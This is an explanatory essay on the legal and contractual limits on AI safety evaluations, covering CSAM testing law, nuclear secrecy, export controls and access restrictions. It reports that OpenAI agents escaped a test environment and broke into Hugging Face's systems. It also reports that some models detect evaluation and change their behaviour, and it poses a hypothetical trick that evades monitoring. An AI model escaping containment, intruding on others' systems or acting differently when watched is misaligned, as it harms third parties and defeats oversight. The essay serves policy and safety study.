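# Legal and contractual limits on AI safety evaluations, and what they leave untested

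## What the scope of an evaluation is and how rules narrow it

An evaluation of an AI system is a structured test of what the system can do, or tends to do, to judge its risks. Researchers usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations look for abilities, such as breaking into a computer network. Others look for conduct that nobody asked for, such as lying about whether a task is finished. Red teaming is a form of evaluation in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. The term comes from computer security, where a red team has permission to imitate an attacker. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses it for testing by outsiders, with or without the company's consent. Much of the legal trouble arises when testers lack that consent.

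Criminal statutes, secrecy rules, treaties, terms of service and negotiated contracts determine which of these tests may be run, on which systems and by whom, and how much of the results the public may read. Where these rules prevent a test, evidence about a possibly dangerous system either does not exist or is held only in a company's files.

### Who tests, when, and for what decisions

Developers test their own models in-house. They also invite or hire outsiders, such as the nonprofits SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies what models can do on their own. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also examine some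 models before release. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

Independent researchers typically have an ordinary account and no agreement with anyone. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) value them for their numbers (thousands of people are willing to do this work), variety, and lack of commercial ties to the developer. The report reserves the term "third party" for people without such ties. Most later writers call any person or body outside the developer a third-party evaluator, whether or not a contract binds them.

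Outside evaluators have mostly worked in the weeks before a release, testing a near-final version over the internet through a programming interface (an API). Independent researchers begin testing after release. In a newer arrangement, the embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR piloted this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that some risks arise from how a developer uses its models internally, and that a tester with only API access can hardly see them.

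Developers use evaluation results to decide when and how to release a model. They may postpone the release, train the model to decline certain requests, or give the full version only to selected customers. Typically, a developer tests the model, fixes the problems it finds and tests again before deciding, then reports part of this in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. Customers, insurers and legislators rely on these documents, often without knowing what the testers were unable to try.

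### Five questions that fix the scope

The scope of an evaluation consists of the design the testers examined, the behaviours they looked for, the methods they used, the access they had and the period over which they worked. A design is a system as built and configured, with its model, training stage, safeguards, tools and setting of use.

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chatbot called Penny, and an evaluator reports that Penny refused 490 of 500 requests for help with fraud. Over one week in March, the testers sent plain requests in English through the API to a version without memory or tools, and they saw only the replies. Each of these details affects what the result shows.

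The version of Penny that customers use remembers earlier conversations and can make payments, so the score describes one component of the product and doesn't show how the whole product behaves. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a study of barriers to testing consumer health chatbots, makes the same point about real products, noting that a study through an API may miss behaviour that depends on account memory or on safety layers in the consumer interface.

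The 490 refusals are no guide to other behaviours, such as whether Penny reveals one customer's balance to another. The testers' methods also affect what the result shows. A refusal rate of 98 per cent against plain requests shows how Penny handles a clumsy fraudster. The same rate would be much more reassuring if the testers had rephrased their requests, persisted and switched languages, because outside researchers have repeatedly got past the safeguards of released models in these ways, including by writing in languages with little training data.

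A tester who sees only Penny's replies can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge to help a fraudster or could help but refuses. A tester who gets a copy without the refusal training can find out, and the difference determines how much harm a successful attack on the safeguards would do. Access levels range from ordinary queries to the model's weights, its reasoning traces and the company's internal records, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) offers a taxonomy of them. The period of an evaluation also limits what its results cover. If the bank replaces the underlying model in April, the March figure applies to a product that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them.

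In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices under narrow terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists them: three researchers, six days, seven questions agreed beforehand, no chance to query the main model involved, and a right for OpenAI to redact non-public information. The investigators could learn a great deal from transcripts, but they could not check whether the episode was a fluke in the usual way, by putting the model back into a similar situation and watching what it did.

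### Five situations that look alike from outside

When a system card reports no result for some danger, there are at least five possible explanations.

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that creating certain AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in the United States, and that no exemption lets even an approved organisation test whether an AI system can produce it.

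**The test needs permission.** In England and Wales, section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a "technology testing defence", under which the government may authorise approved organisations to run tests involving the same material. The section is in force, but the authorities are still building the scheme, so a tester who wants to rely on it is for now little better off than an American one. Permission can also come from a company, whose terms of service may prohibit a test that it could allow at any time.

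**The test is lawful, but whoever controls the system refuses access.** In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood could not query the main model because OpenAI did not make it available to them, though no statute stopped them from querying it.

**A contract can let an evaluator run a test but stop it from publishing the result.** Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from including confidential information in its report without the developer's consent. If the developer refuses, only the few people who already know the evidence can assess it.

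No law mandates outside evaluation of AI models or settles how extensive it should be, NPR reported in September 2026. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House that month is voluntary, and so are the agreements through which CAISI works (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Charnock and colleagues cite two sets of rules that do create some obligations. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute, but the audit need not include any new test of a model. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI undertake to have independent evaluators test their models, but the code binds only those who sign it.

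These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Only a legislature can lift a criminal ban. A licensing office can grant a missing permission, and a developer can open its systems or waive a confidentiality clause. A missing duty requires a new rule, while the other cases require relaxing an existing one. A single test can also face several obstacles in a row. A researcher might obtain government authorisation but fail to get the model from its developer, then eventually get it and find that the contract forbids her to publish the results.

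### Legal gaps and practical gaps

Many tests do not happen because they cost too much, the right people are not available, or nobody knows how to do them properly. To tell these cases from the ones caused by rules, it helps to imagine that the rule is gone, or that the person who holds the right has given written consent, while budgets, staff and methods stay the same. The gap is legal or contractual if the test would then go ahead, and practical if it would not.

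Evaluation awareness is a practical gap that no permission would close. Some models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to study models that think they are being watched.

Other cases combine different kinds of limits. The Hugging Face investigators had limited access because they could not query the model. They also lacked the capacity to read all their material and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Criminal law restricts tests for abuse imagery, but Mai and colleagues also mention the toll on the researchers who must look at the results, which would remain if the law changed.

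A shortage of time is a contractual limit when the developer controls the evaluation period. SecureBio agreed to five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before its release, received four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. OpenAI controlled the period, and a longer agreement would have let the same team do more.

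An evaluator who is refused access to a model's internals can sometimes make up for part of the loss by paying for more queries or a larger auditing model. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make, and how much they could see inside the model under test. Queries and size mattered more than internal access when the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. But access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another, so an evaluator could not count on extra queries to replace it there. The models under test in both experiments were small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, and the trade-off may be different for a commercial chatbot.

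### Two hard cases

Suppose a researcher with a paid account wants to test whether a popular chatbot will help someone stalk a former partner. She has the skill, the prompts and the time, but the company's terms forbid such prompts, and she drops the project because she fears a lawsuit. She has access to the model. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most major models are available in some form and that the real question is whether evaluators have permission to test them. It is also uncertain whether she would break the criminal law. The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has no exemption for research. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, but how it applies to adversarial attacks on AI is still an open question, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025).

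Her case is best classed as missing permission. She lacks a safe harbour, which is a promise or a law that protects good-faith testing from prosecution, lawsuits or account suspension, on stated conditions. If she would run the test with that protection, the gap in testing has a legal cause, even if the company would never have sued. It is harder to say how common such cases are. Longpre and colleagues document suspensions of researchers' accounts without warning, but their wider account of discouraged research rests on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. This is good evidence that researchers are discouraged, but it gives little indication of how often. They also describe researchers running milder tests instead, for instance using text where images would have been more revealing.

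The other case involves two rival developers. Developer A tests its own model and discovers a trick that lets the model evade its monitoring software. An evaluator at developer B would like to try the trick there, but A's confidentiality agreement with a supplier prevents A from sharing it. The agreement restricts disclosure, and telling one outsider is publication on a small scale, so the case belongs with results that a tester may obtain but not publish. The resulting gap is in B's testing, where it looks like a practical limit because B's evaluator has simply not thought of the trick. The loss may be serious, because methods for defeating one language model's safeguards often work on others. If A were free to share its finding but chose not to, the gap would result from the absence of a duty to share, not from a restriction.

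The case is invented, but it reflects a real worry. Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies feared embedded evaluators might carry proprietary information to competitors, and that the measures under discussion included barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

### Why the restrictions exist

Some of these limits protect secrets and property. Even ordinary API access lets a determined user extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of the model, and deeper access exposes more. Brundage and colleagues want much more outside scrutiny, but they accept that many details should stay confidential, including how a model might assist with chemical or biological weapons. Limits also protect people, such as users whose private conversations an evaluator might read. Terms of service that obstruct careful researchers also stop many malicious users, and a company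 cannot always tell the two apart.

The last reason is that a test can cause the harm it is meant to measure. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing. Testing for abuse imagery can cause harm even without an accident, because showing that a model can generate the material means generating it.

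## Testing for output that is a crime to produce

Evaluators can usually study a dangerous ability without causing the harm it enables. For example, they can test whether a model can break into a computer network by letting it attack a practice network. Tests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) have no such substitute, because the law punishes people for making or possessing the image itself. A tester whose model produces one has probably committed an offence.

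The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that traces abuse imagery online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, more than 260 times as many as the year before, according to figures in the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included pictures of real abuse. But the models that companies market to the general public could also produce such images, possibly by accident, and those companies are the most likely to want to test for them.

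### Federal and state law in the United States

*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes more than one form of AI-generated CSAM. Some images show children who do not exist, although the models that produce them have commonly been trained on actual abuse imagery. Others, known as "morphed" images, alter an innocent picture of a real child, and federal law has long banned them. AI-generated CSAM in general is also illegal, with some nuances, according to Mithani. Those nuances are of little use to a tester, who can't be sure beforehand what a model will return.

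Mithani reported in September 2025 that federal law made no exception for testing, and Mai and colleagues still found none in 2026. Mithani adds that only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of CSAM from online companies, has federal authorisation to handle it. The law restricts even organisations that work against child abuse, such as Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual exploitation. When one of its models performs badly, Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who may lawfully store and review the material, whereas a software team would normally look at the failures itself, change something and try again.

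Some states have made exceptions. Arkansas, for example, has one for adversarial testing in its law on possessing CSAM. It protects a tester only from the state's own prosecutors, because a state can't suspend a federal statute. A tester in Arkansas could meet every condition of the exception and still face federal charges over the same image. Other states' laws are a further problem for a company with staff or servers in several places, since dozens of states have now passed laws on AI-generated CSAM, by Pfefferkorn's count.

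### How far the law holds testing back

The main American research on the subject comes from Stanford. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Pfefferkorn and her co-authors interviewed 52 people, mostly in the United States and found largely through existing contacts. Nine worked for nongovernmental organisations, the largest group, and eight for online platforms, a category that included AI companies. Others were academics, police officers, state legislators, victims and staff of the National Center. The team also obtained documents from four public school districts, because much of the study concerned pupils who use "nudify" apps to turn photographs of their classmates into fake nudes.

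The study recommends that Congress let technology companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that people who red-team for CSAM now work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders observe no such limits. She said a company that sincerely wants to make its model safer may face legal risk for trying.

This is better evidence that the obstacle exists than of how large it is. At most eight of the interviewees could speak from inside a platform, and the researchers could not interview any vendors of AI red-teaming services, who would know best which jobs they turn down. Mithani's article gives one direct example, from David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn. He said that his organisation would do more red teaming itself if it could, but holds back because nobody is certain which parts of the work are legally risky.

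It is harder to tell what testing the large developers do. In 2024 several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site CivitAI, committed to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. That work could expose their staff to prosecution, and few of them discuss it publicly. Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but it has not explained how. Fear of the law may well be the reason for this silence. As a result, a reader of a system card can't tell whether a developer tests carefully without disclosing it or doesn't test at all.

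### Testing the parts separately

In Britain too, most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to the AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. One substitute is to test for the component concepts separately, which a developer can do without producing anything illegal. Thorn reasons that a model that can draw both children and nude adults can also produce sexual images of children. Researchers call this ability to combine separately learned concepts compositionality. Developers can also try to remove one of the concepts by filtering the training data.

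The method works well as a warning. If a model has both components, its developer should assume it can combine them and build safeguards against that. The method is much less useful for judging the safeguards themselves. Two image models might be equally good at drawing children and nude adults, but one might have careful filters on requests and outputs while the other has hardly any. A component test would give the same result for both, even though the second model would be far easier to misuse.

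Filtering training data may not ensure that a model can't draw a concept, although a model that has never seen the concept should have trouble drawing it. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is on a team studying this, and she described a preliminary result to Mithani. The team automatically removed about 94 per cent of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, and the resulting model could still produce a combined concept, a child wearing glasses.

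The remaining 6 per cent may explain why. If a training set held a million pictures of children, a filter of that strength would leave 60,000, which may be plenty to learn from. A developer therefore can't infer from the share of images it removed that the model has lost the concept or can no longer combine it with others, and has to check what the model produces.

Redmiles's result is preliminary and does not show that filtering is useless. The combination tested was harmless and occurs in many ordinary photographs, so some of the pictures left after filtering may have shown it. A combination absent from the training data might be harder for the model to produce. Measuring how well harmless combinations predict the illegal one would require testing the illegal one, which is forbidden.

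### The British testing defence

British law has treated realistic synthetic images like photographs since 1994, when Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs" (Mondaq, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). The term covers any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. A 2009 law covers certain images that don't look like photographs. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law either blocks companies from testing whether an AI system can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or makes such testing a significant legal risk. Without such tests, developers can't tell when a safeguard fails or whether a repair has worked.

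Parliament addressed this problem with the technology testing defence in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which extend to the whole United Kingdom. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) create the defence by regulations, but protects no one by itself. The minister must consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers, and Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect. Even then, a tester needs an authorisation from the minister.

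**Who may test.** The Act doesn't list eligible organisations or set qualifications for testers. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers mention AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and AISI expects "a small number of organisations". Civil servants could also receive authorisation. Parliament will not vote on individual testers, because the government regards choosing testers and setting conditions as essentially a contractual or regulatory matter.

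Authorised people may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material. This would apply to an inquiry into a tool found in an offender's possession. They may also test whether a technology could be used to create such material, which is the ordinary safety test of a commercial product. The Act also covers activities "in connection with" testing, so regulations could presumably protect a tester who stores the results for analysis.

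An earlier version of the bill covered only tests for investigating CSAM image generators. In November 2025 the government widened it to other illegal images, as Hanson (2025) explains in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. Section 112 now lists the offences to which regulations may provide a defence, including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating intimate images of adults without their consent. Because the list includes both the 1978 offence and the 2009 one, an authorised tester would not have to worry about whether an image looks enough like a photograph to fall under the 1978 one.

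Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images, but the list in section 112 does not include that offence. A tester who adapts a model to see how easily it becomes such a tool would have to rely on the offence's own defences, for example by proving that she acted to prevent crime. Ministers can add the offence to the list by further regulations.

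The regulations may set conditions for authorised testing or let the minister set them, and may give the minister the power to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They may also require testers to pay fees that cover the government's costs, and make breaking a condition a separate crime, punishable by at most a fine. The government wanted the option of creating this crime because an authorised tester might substantially fail to follow the safety rules. AISI and the Home Office are to consult industry, child-safety groups, police and academics on the details. A planned expert group will work on preventing leaks, protecting sensitive data and supporting researchers whom the testing may distress, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

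Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, so the minister can now make the regulations. As of late August, no regulations or names of authorised testers were publicly known.

The range of forbidden output is growing. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that from 6 November 2026 it is an offence to possess or publish pornographic images of strangulation, including AI-generated ones that a reasonable person would take to show real people. Section 112 lists this offence too. Until regulations arrive, a tester whose model produced such an image would have to prove, as a defence, that she had a legitimate reason for possessing it. The ban on making indecent images of children has no equally general defence.

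Another offence in the Act was not yet in force in late August. It will carry up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying a CSAM image generator. The UK government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. But a safety tester may want to know how easily an offender could adapt a model, and the direct way to find out is to adapt it. The testing defence could cover her, because section 112 also lists this offence. A tester without authorisation might argue that she acted to prevent crime, which is also a defence, but she would have to prove it in court.

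### Germany's exemption for professional duties

Section 184b of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to obtain or possess realistic child abuse images, including artificial ones. The exemption depends on the purpose of the act, which must be exclusively to carry out state functions, tasks under an agreement with a competent public authority, or official or professional duties. A German tester therefore doesn't need a minister to designate her, but she does need to convince a prosecutor, and perhaps a judge, that the exemption covers her work, because its text does not mention AI testing.

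A company that has signed an agreement with a public authority would have a good argument that it is protected. An employee following only the company's own safety policy would have a weaker argument, and would be personally criminally liable if it failed. Germany's open wording could protect more people than the British scheme, but they can't be sure of that protection in advance. British authorisation should give a few organisations near certainty of protection and leave the others without any.

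### The argument for an American safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrowly drawn safe harbour for red teaming, because tens of millions of people use the large companies' models every day and a weakness in one of them could do a great deal of damage. It is not clear how much of the present abuse comes from those models. Nudify apps need no skill to use, and offenders also adapt open models themselves and sell the results. The IWF found a web page with links to adapted models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. A safe harbour would not lead the people who make such tools to test for this weakness, because it is their selling point.

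The argument also requires that developers can't find and fix weaknesses without direct tests, and the case for this is strong. Component tests reveal almost nothing about safeguards, and Redmiles's result suggests that filtering training data provides little reassurance. While direct tests are illegal, nobody can show that these substitutes predict what a direct test would find. Even a very small scheme would therefore be valuable, because a few authorised testers could run both kinds of test on the same models and tell everyone else how far to trust the lawful one.

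Accounts from Thorn and the British government support the claim that the law, rather than cost or lack of interest, prevents the tests. The evidence is mixed for the biggest developers, since at least one of them, Anthropic, says it already tests. Legal protection might affect how thoroughly these companies test more than whether they test at all. It would probably also change what they are willing to publish.

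Finally, the tests must prevent more harm than they cause. A test image might resemble a real child, it might leak, and somebody may have to look at it. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who presented the British defence to the House of Lords, promised rigorous oversight and strict mandatory safeguards (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The Act leaves open matters that will determine whether the safeguards are good enough, such as how many images a tester may generate and how soon she must destroy them.

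The executive branch could act as well as Congress. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, much as it did for security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. Pfefferkorn points out that a later administration can withdraw either one, and that President Trump revoked his predecessor's orders on AI within days of taking office. A company could also make a private agreement with the department, but prosecutors can't negotiate with every developer individually. She prefers a short statute modeled on the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies keep their CSAM reports for longer and passed the Senate by unanimous consent.

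Some people fear that offenders would pose as safety workers to claim the protection. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. Impostors would be much easier to spot, since the company could confirm or deny the connection. The limit would also exclude independent researchers, so only people the developer had chosen would be allowed to look for the weakness. The British system deals with impostors through individual authorisations instead, and could admit a charity that no developer had hired.

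Pfefferkorn has encountered the view in Congress that a safe harbour would help big technology companies when they deserve punishment. She finds this hard to reconcile with the simultaneous push to free AI companies from regulation, and notes that generating CSAM is not a business case for innovation. The protection would spare large companies some legal risk, but only when they test their own products for a defect, and children would benefit most from a fix. A statute could also make clear that the immunity covers only the testing and does not protect a company that finds a weakness and releases the model anyway.

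Child-protection groups have objected that permitting tests is not enough. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the testing defence but said that testing should be mandatory. She has a point, because a company that is allowed to test can still choose not to find out what its model produces. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 about making such tests compulsory, the minister Kanishka Narayan made no commitment and said that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

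A government has to permit these tests before it can require them, since it can hardly order a company to run a test for which it would prosecute the company's staff. A later duty to test would need enough authorised testers to do the work, but the scheme is designed for a small number of organisations. The duty would also solve only part of the problem because, according to AISI, checks on a base model before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly when people can download the model and run it on their own computers.

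## Weapons knowledge: secrecy law, export controls and weapons treaties

Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon raises a different problem from testing for abuse imagery. Text about weapons is mostly lawful to produce, and much of the science is in textbooks. But checking whether the text is correct can be difficult, because the law may bar an evaluator from writing the most revealing questions, holding the right answers, or doing the experiment that would show whether the model's instructions work.

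### Who can mark answers about nuclear weapons

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category of secret called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*. The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category.

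Restricted Data are secret from the moment they exist, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Under the statute, as published on the government site GovInfo, Restricted Data stay secret until the government decides that they can be published without "undue risk to the common defense and security". The definition does not depend on who produced the data, so read literally, it would cover a correct design detail that a chatbot worked out from public physics, even if nobody at the AI company recognised it.

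It is unclear whether the Act can constitutionally reach that far. In 1979 the government won an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by a writer who said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on it. The Act's main disclosure offence also requires intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or reason to believe that someone will use the data in that way. An evaluator is therefore unlikely to go to prison because a chatbot happens to guess secret weapons data correctly. But her employer's lawyers would be very unlikely to let her design a test to produce such guesses and then publish the results.

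A physicist without a security clearance may be unable to grade a model's answers to questions about weapon design. She can reject any answer that breaks the laws of physics, but several plausible ones may remain, and only someone with access to Restricted Data knows which is right. Access requires a background investigation and a finding that granting it will not endanger "the common defense and security", a phrase used in the clearance provisions on GovInfo.

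A cleared official could mark the answers for her, but she could eventually work out the whole key by changing one answer at a time, resubmitting the test and seeing how her total changed. The official therefore has to keep the marks secret too, or release only a very general verdict.

### The government's tests of Claude

Anthropic dealt with this problem by letting government specialists do the testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, looking for answers that could help someone develop nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in a top-secret environment. Firstpost reported that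 the specialists would also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the project's planned end in February 2025, and Anthropic later said that the work was continuing.

Anthropic's public account describes the collaboration in some detail but gives no findings about any model, including whether Claude ever gave a dangerous answer or whether newer versions did so more often than older ones. There is good reason to withhold these findings, because a report that a certain model had answered a certain question correctly would show a would-be bomb-maker where to find the answer and confirm that it was right.

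The results Anthropic did publish concern a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA used its red teaming to draw up a list of warning signs, worded so that it could lawfully share them with a private company. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and tested it on invented conversations based on examples from the NNSA. There were more than 300 of these conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA then checked the classifier's labels. Using invented conversations allowed the agency to protect its secrets and Anthropic to protect its users' privacy.

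The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall. Those figures imply that only about 80 of the 300 test conversations were harmless. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent could get through 80 conversations without a mistake. Harmful conversations are very rare among real users, so even a 1 per cent rate would produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

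Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of its real traffic. The classifier flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which Anthropic recognised as harmless only after another program had summarised several of them together. It also flagged Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running, which is more encouraging than a score on invented examples.

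None of these numbers measures what Claude would tell someone whose conversation the classifier missed. Outsiders also can't judge whether the list of warning signs is complete. The NNSA presumably had to leave out any sign that would reveal a secret, and some of those may be the most informative.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the project "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Gault (2025) also asks in the headline of *Anthropic Has a Plan* whether the plan will work. Khlaaf's objection would be decisive if a model could help only by repeating secrets, but it might also combine public facts or correct a user's mistakes. The NNSA's tests should have shown whether Claude can do this, so the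 agency may well know whether she is right. Its continued work with Anthropic is only weak evidence that she is wrong, because a cautious agency might have continued even after finding nothing.

### Export controls on questions and answers

Information that isn't secret may still be subject to export controls. In the United States, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data about military items, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civilian and military uses. A separate Department of Energy rule covers unclassified nuclear technology.

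Under United States law, showing a controlled file to a foreign colleague within the country counts as an export, just as sending it abroad does. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", because the law treats the information as if it had gone to the colleague's home country. Permanent residents generally don't count as foreign for this purpose. A laboratory in Boston might therefore need a licence to show a visiting French researcher the answer key to a test of chemical weapons knowledge, but not to show it to her American supervisor.

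Published information is largely exempt, so questions taken from open journals rarely cause problems for an evaluator. Questions that draw on an expert's unpublished experience are more likely to cause problems, but they make better tests because the model can't have memorised the answers.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had to screen the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) for this reason. They spent more than $200,000 on 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, which they wanted anyone to be able to use. To avoid asking directly for dangerous knowledge, they asked about things that lead to it, are closely related to it or form part of it.

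Subject experts first flagged any question they thought sensitive, and the team deleted it. Two more experts then reviewed every question in biology and chemistry, the fields that had caused most of the concern. Finally, the team consulted outside lawyers on whether publication would comply with the State and Commerce Department rules. Because the team had already removed the questions that experts considered dangerous, it is hard to say how many the law alone would have kept out.

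The screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test to check whether the public questions were a fair substitute for the more dangerous ones. Two models of the time, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. The team then applied "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Yi-34B's score on the public biology questions fell from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent (guessing would give 25), and its score on the private questions fell to a similar level.

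This evidence is useful, and few other substitute tasks have been checked this way, but it is fairly rough. With 122 questions, chance alone could move a score by about eight percentage points in either direction. Both sets came from the same team and had the same format, and chemistry had no comparable check.

The check also compared one written exam with another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may miss dangers that appear only when a model helps with a whole project. They consider a low score good evidence that a model lacks the necessary knowledge, but they don't treat a high score as proof that the model could help someone build a weapon. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that the models had probably seen in training, so a model could also score well from memory. GPT-4 already answered 81.6 per cent of the biology questions correctly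 in 2024, and an even higher score would have been little evidence of what a person could do with its help.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Export controls can also cut off a foreign evaluator's access to the model itself. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order included foreigners living in the United States, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

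Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had additional safeguards and had been on general sale for only a few days, while Mythos 5 was available to selected customers, including cyber defenders and biology researchers. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and said it exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June.

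The order applied to "all access", according to the company statement in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. That would include access by foreign testers, although the order was not about test questions and nothing suggests it was meant to stop evaluations. Britain's AISI was among the organisations that tested Fable 5 before its launch, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. If the order had come a few weeks earlier, most of AISI's staff presumably could not have taken part. The timing was also awkward because the obvious way to find out whether a bypass is serious, or whether a repair works, is to have many people try it.

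The order lasted only 18 days, but other obstacles to outside testing have lasted longer. While the models were unavailable, Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, examined Anthropic's system card. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because Anthropic used internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. These would have hindered reproduction even if the models had stayed on sale.

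### What the weapons conventions allow in a laboratory

In biology and chemistry, an evaluator can grade a model's text and can also run experiments that test what people can do with the model's help. International law limits how realistic these experiments can be.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries from developing, producing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. It has no list of banned agents, and a laboratory may therefore hold a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine, but not in a quantity that no vaccine project could need. The convention bans outright weapons and delivery equipment designed to use these agents for hostile purposes.

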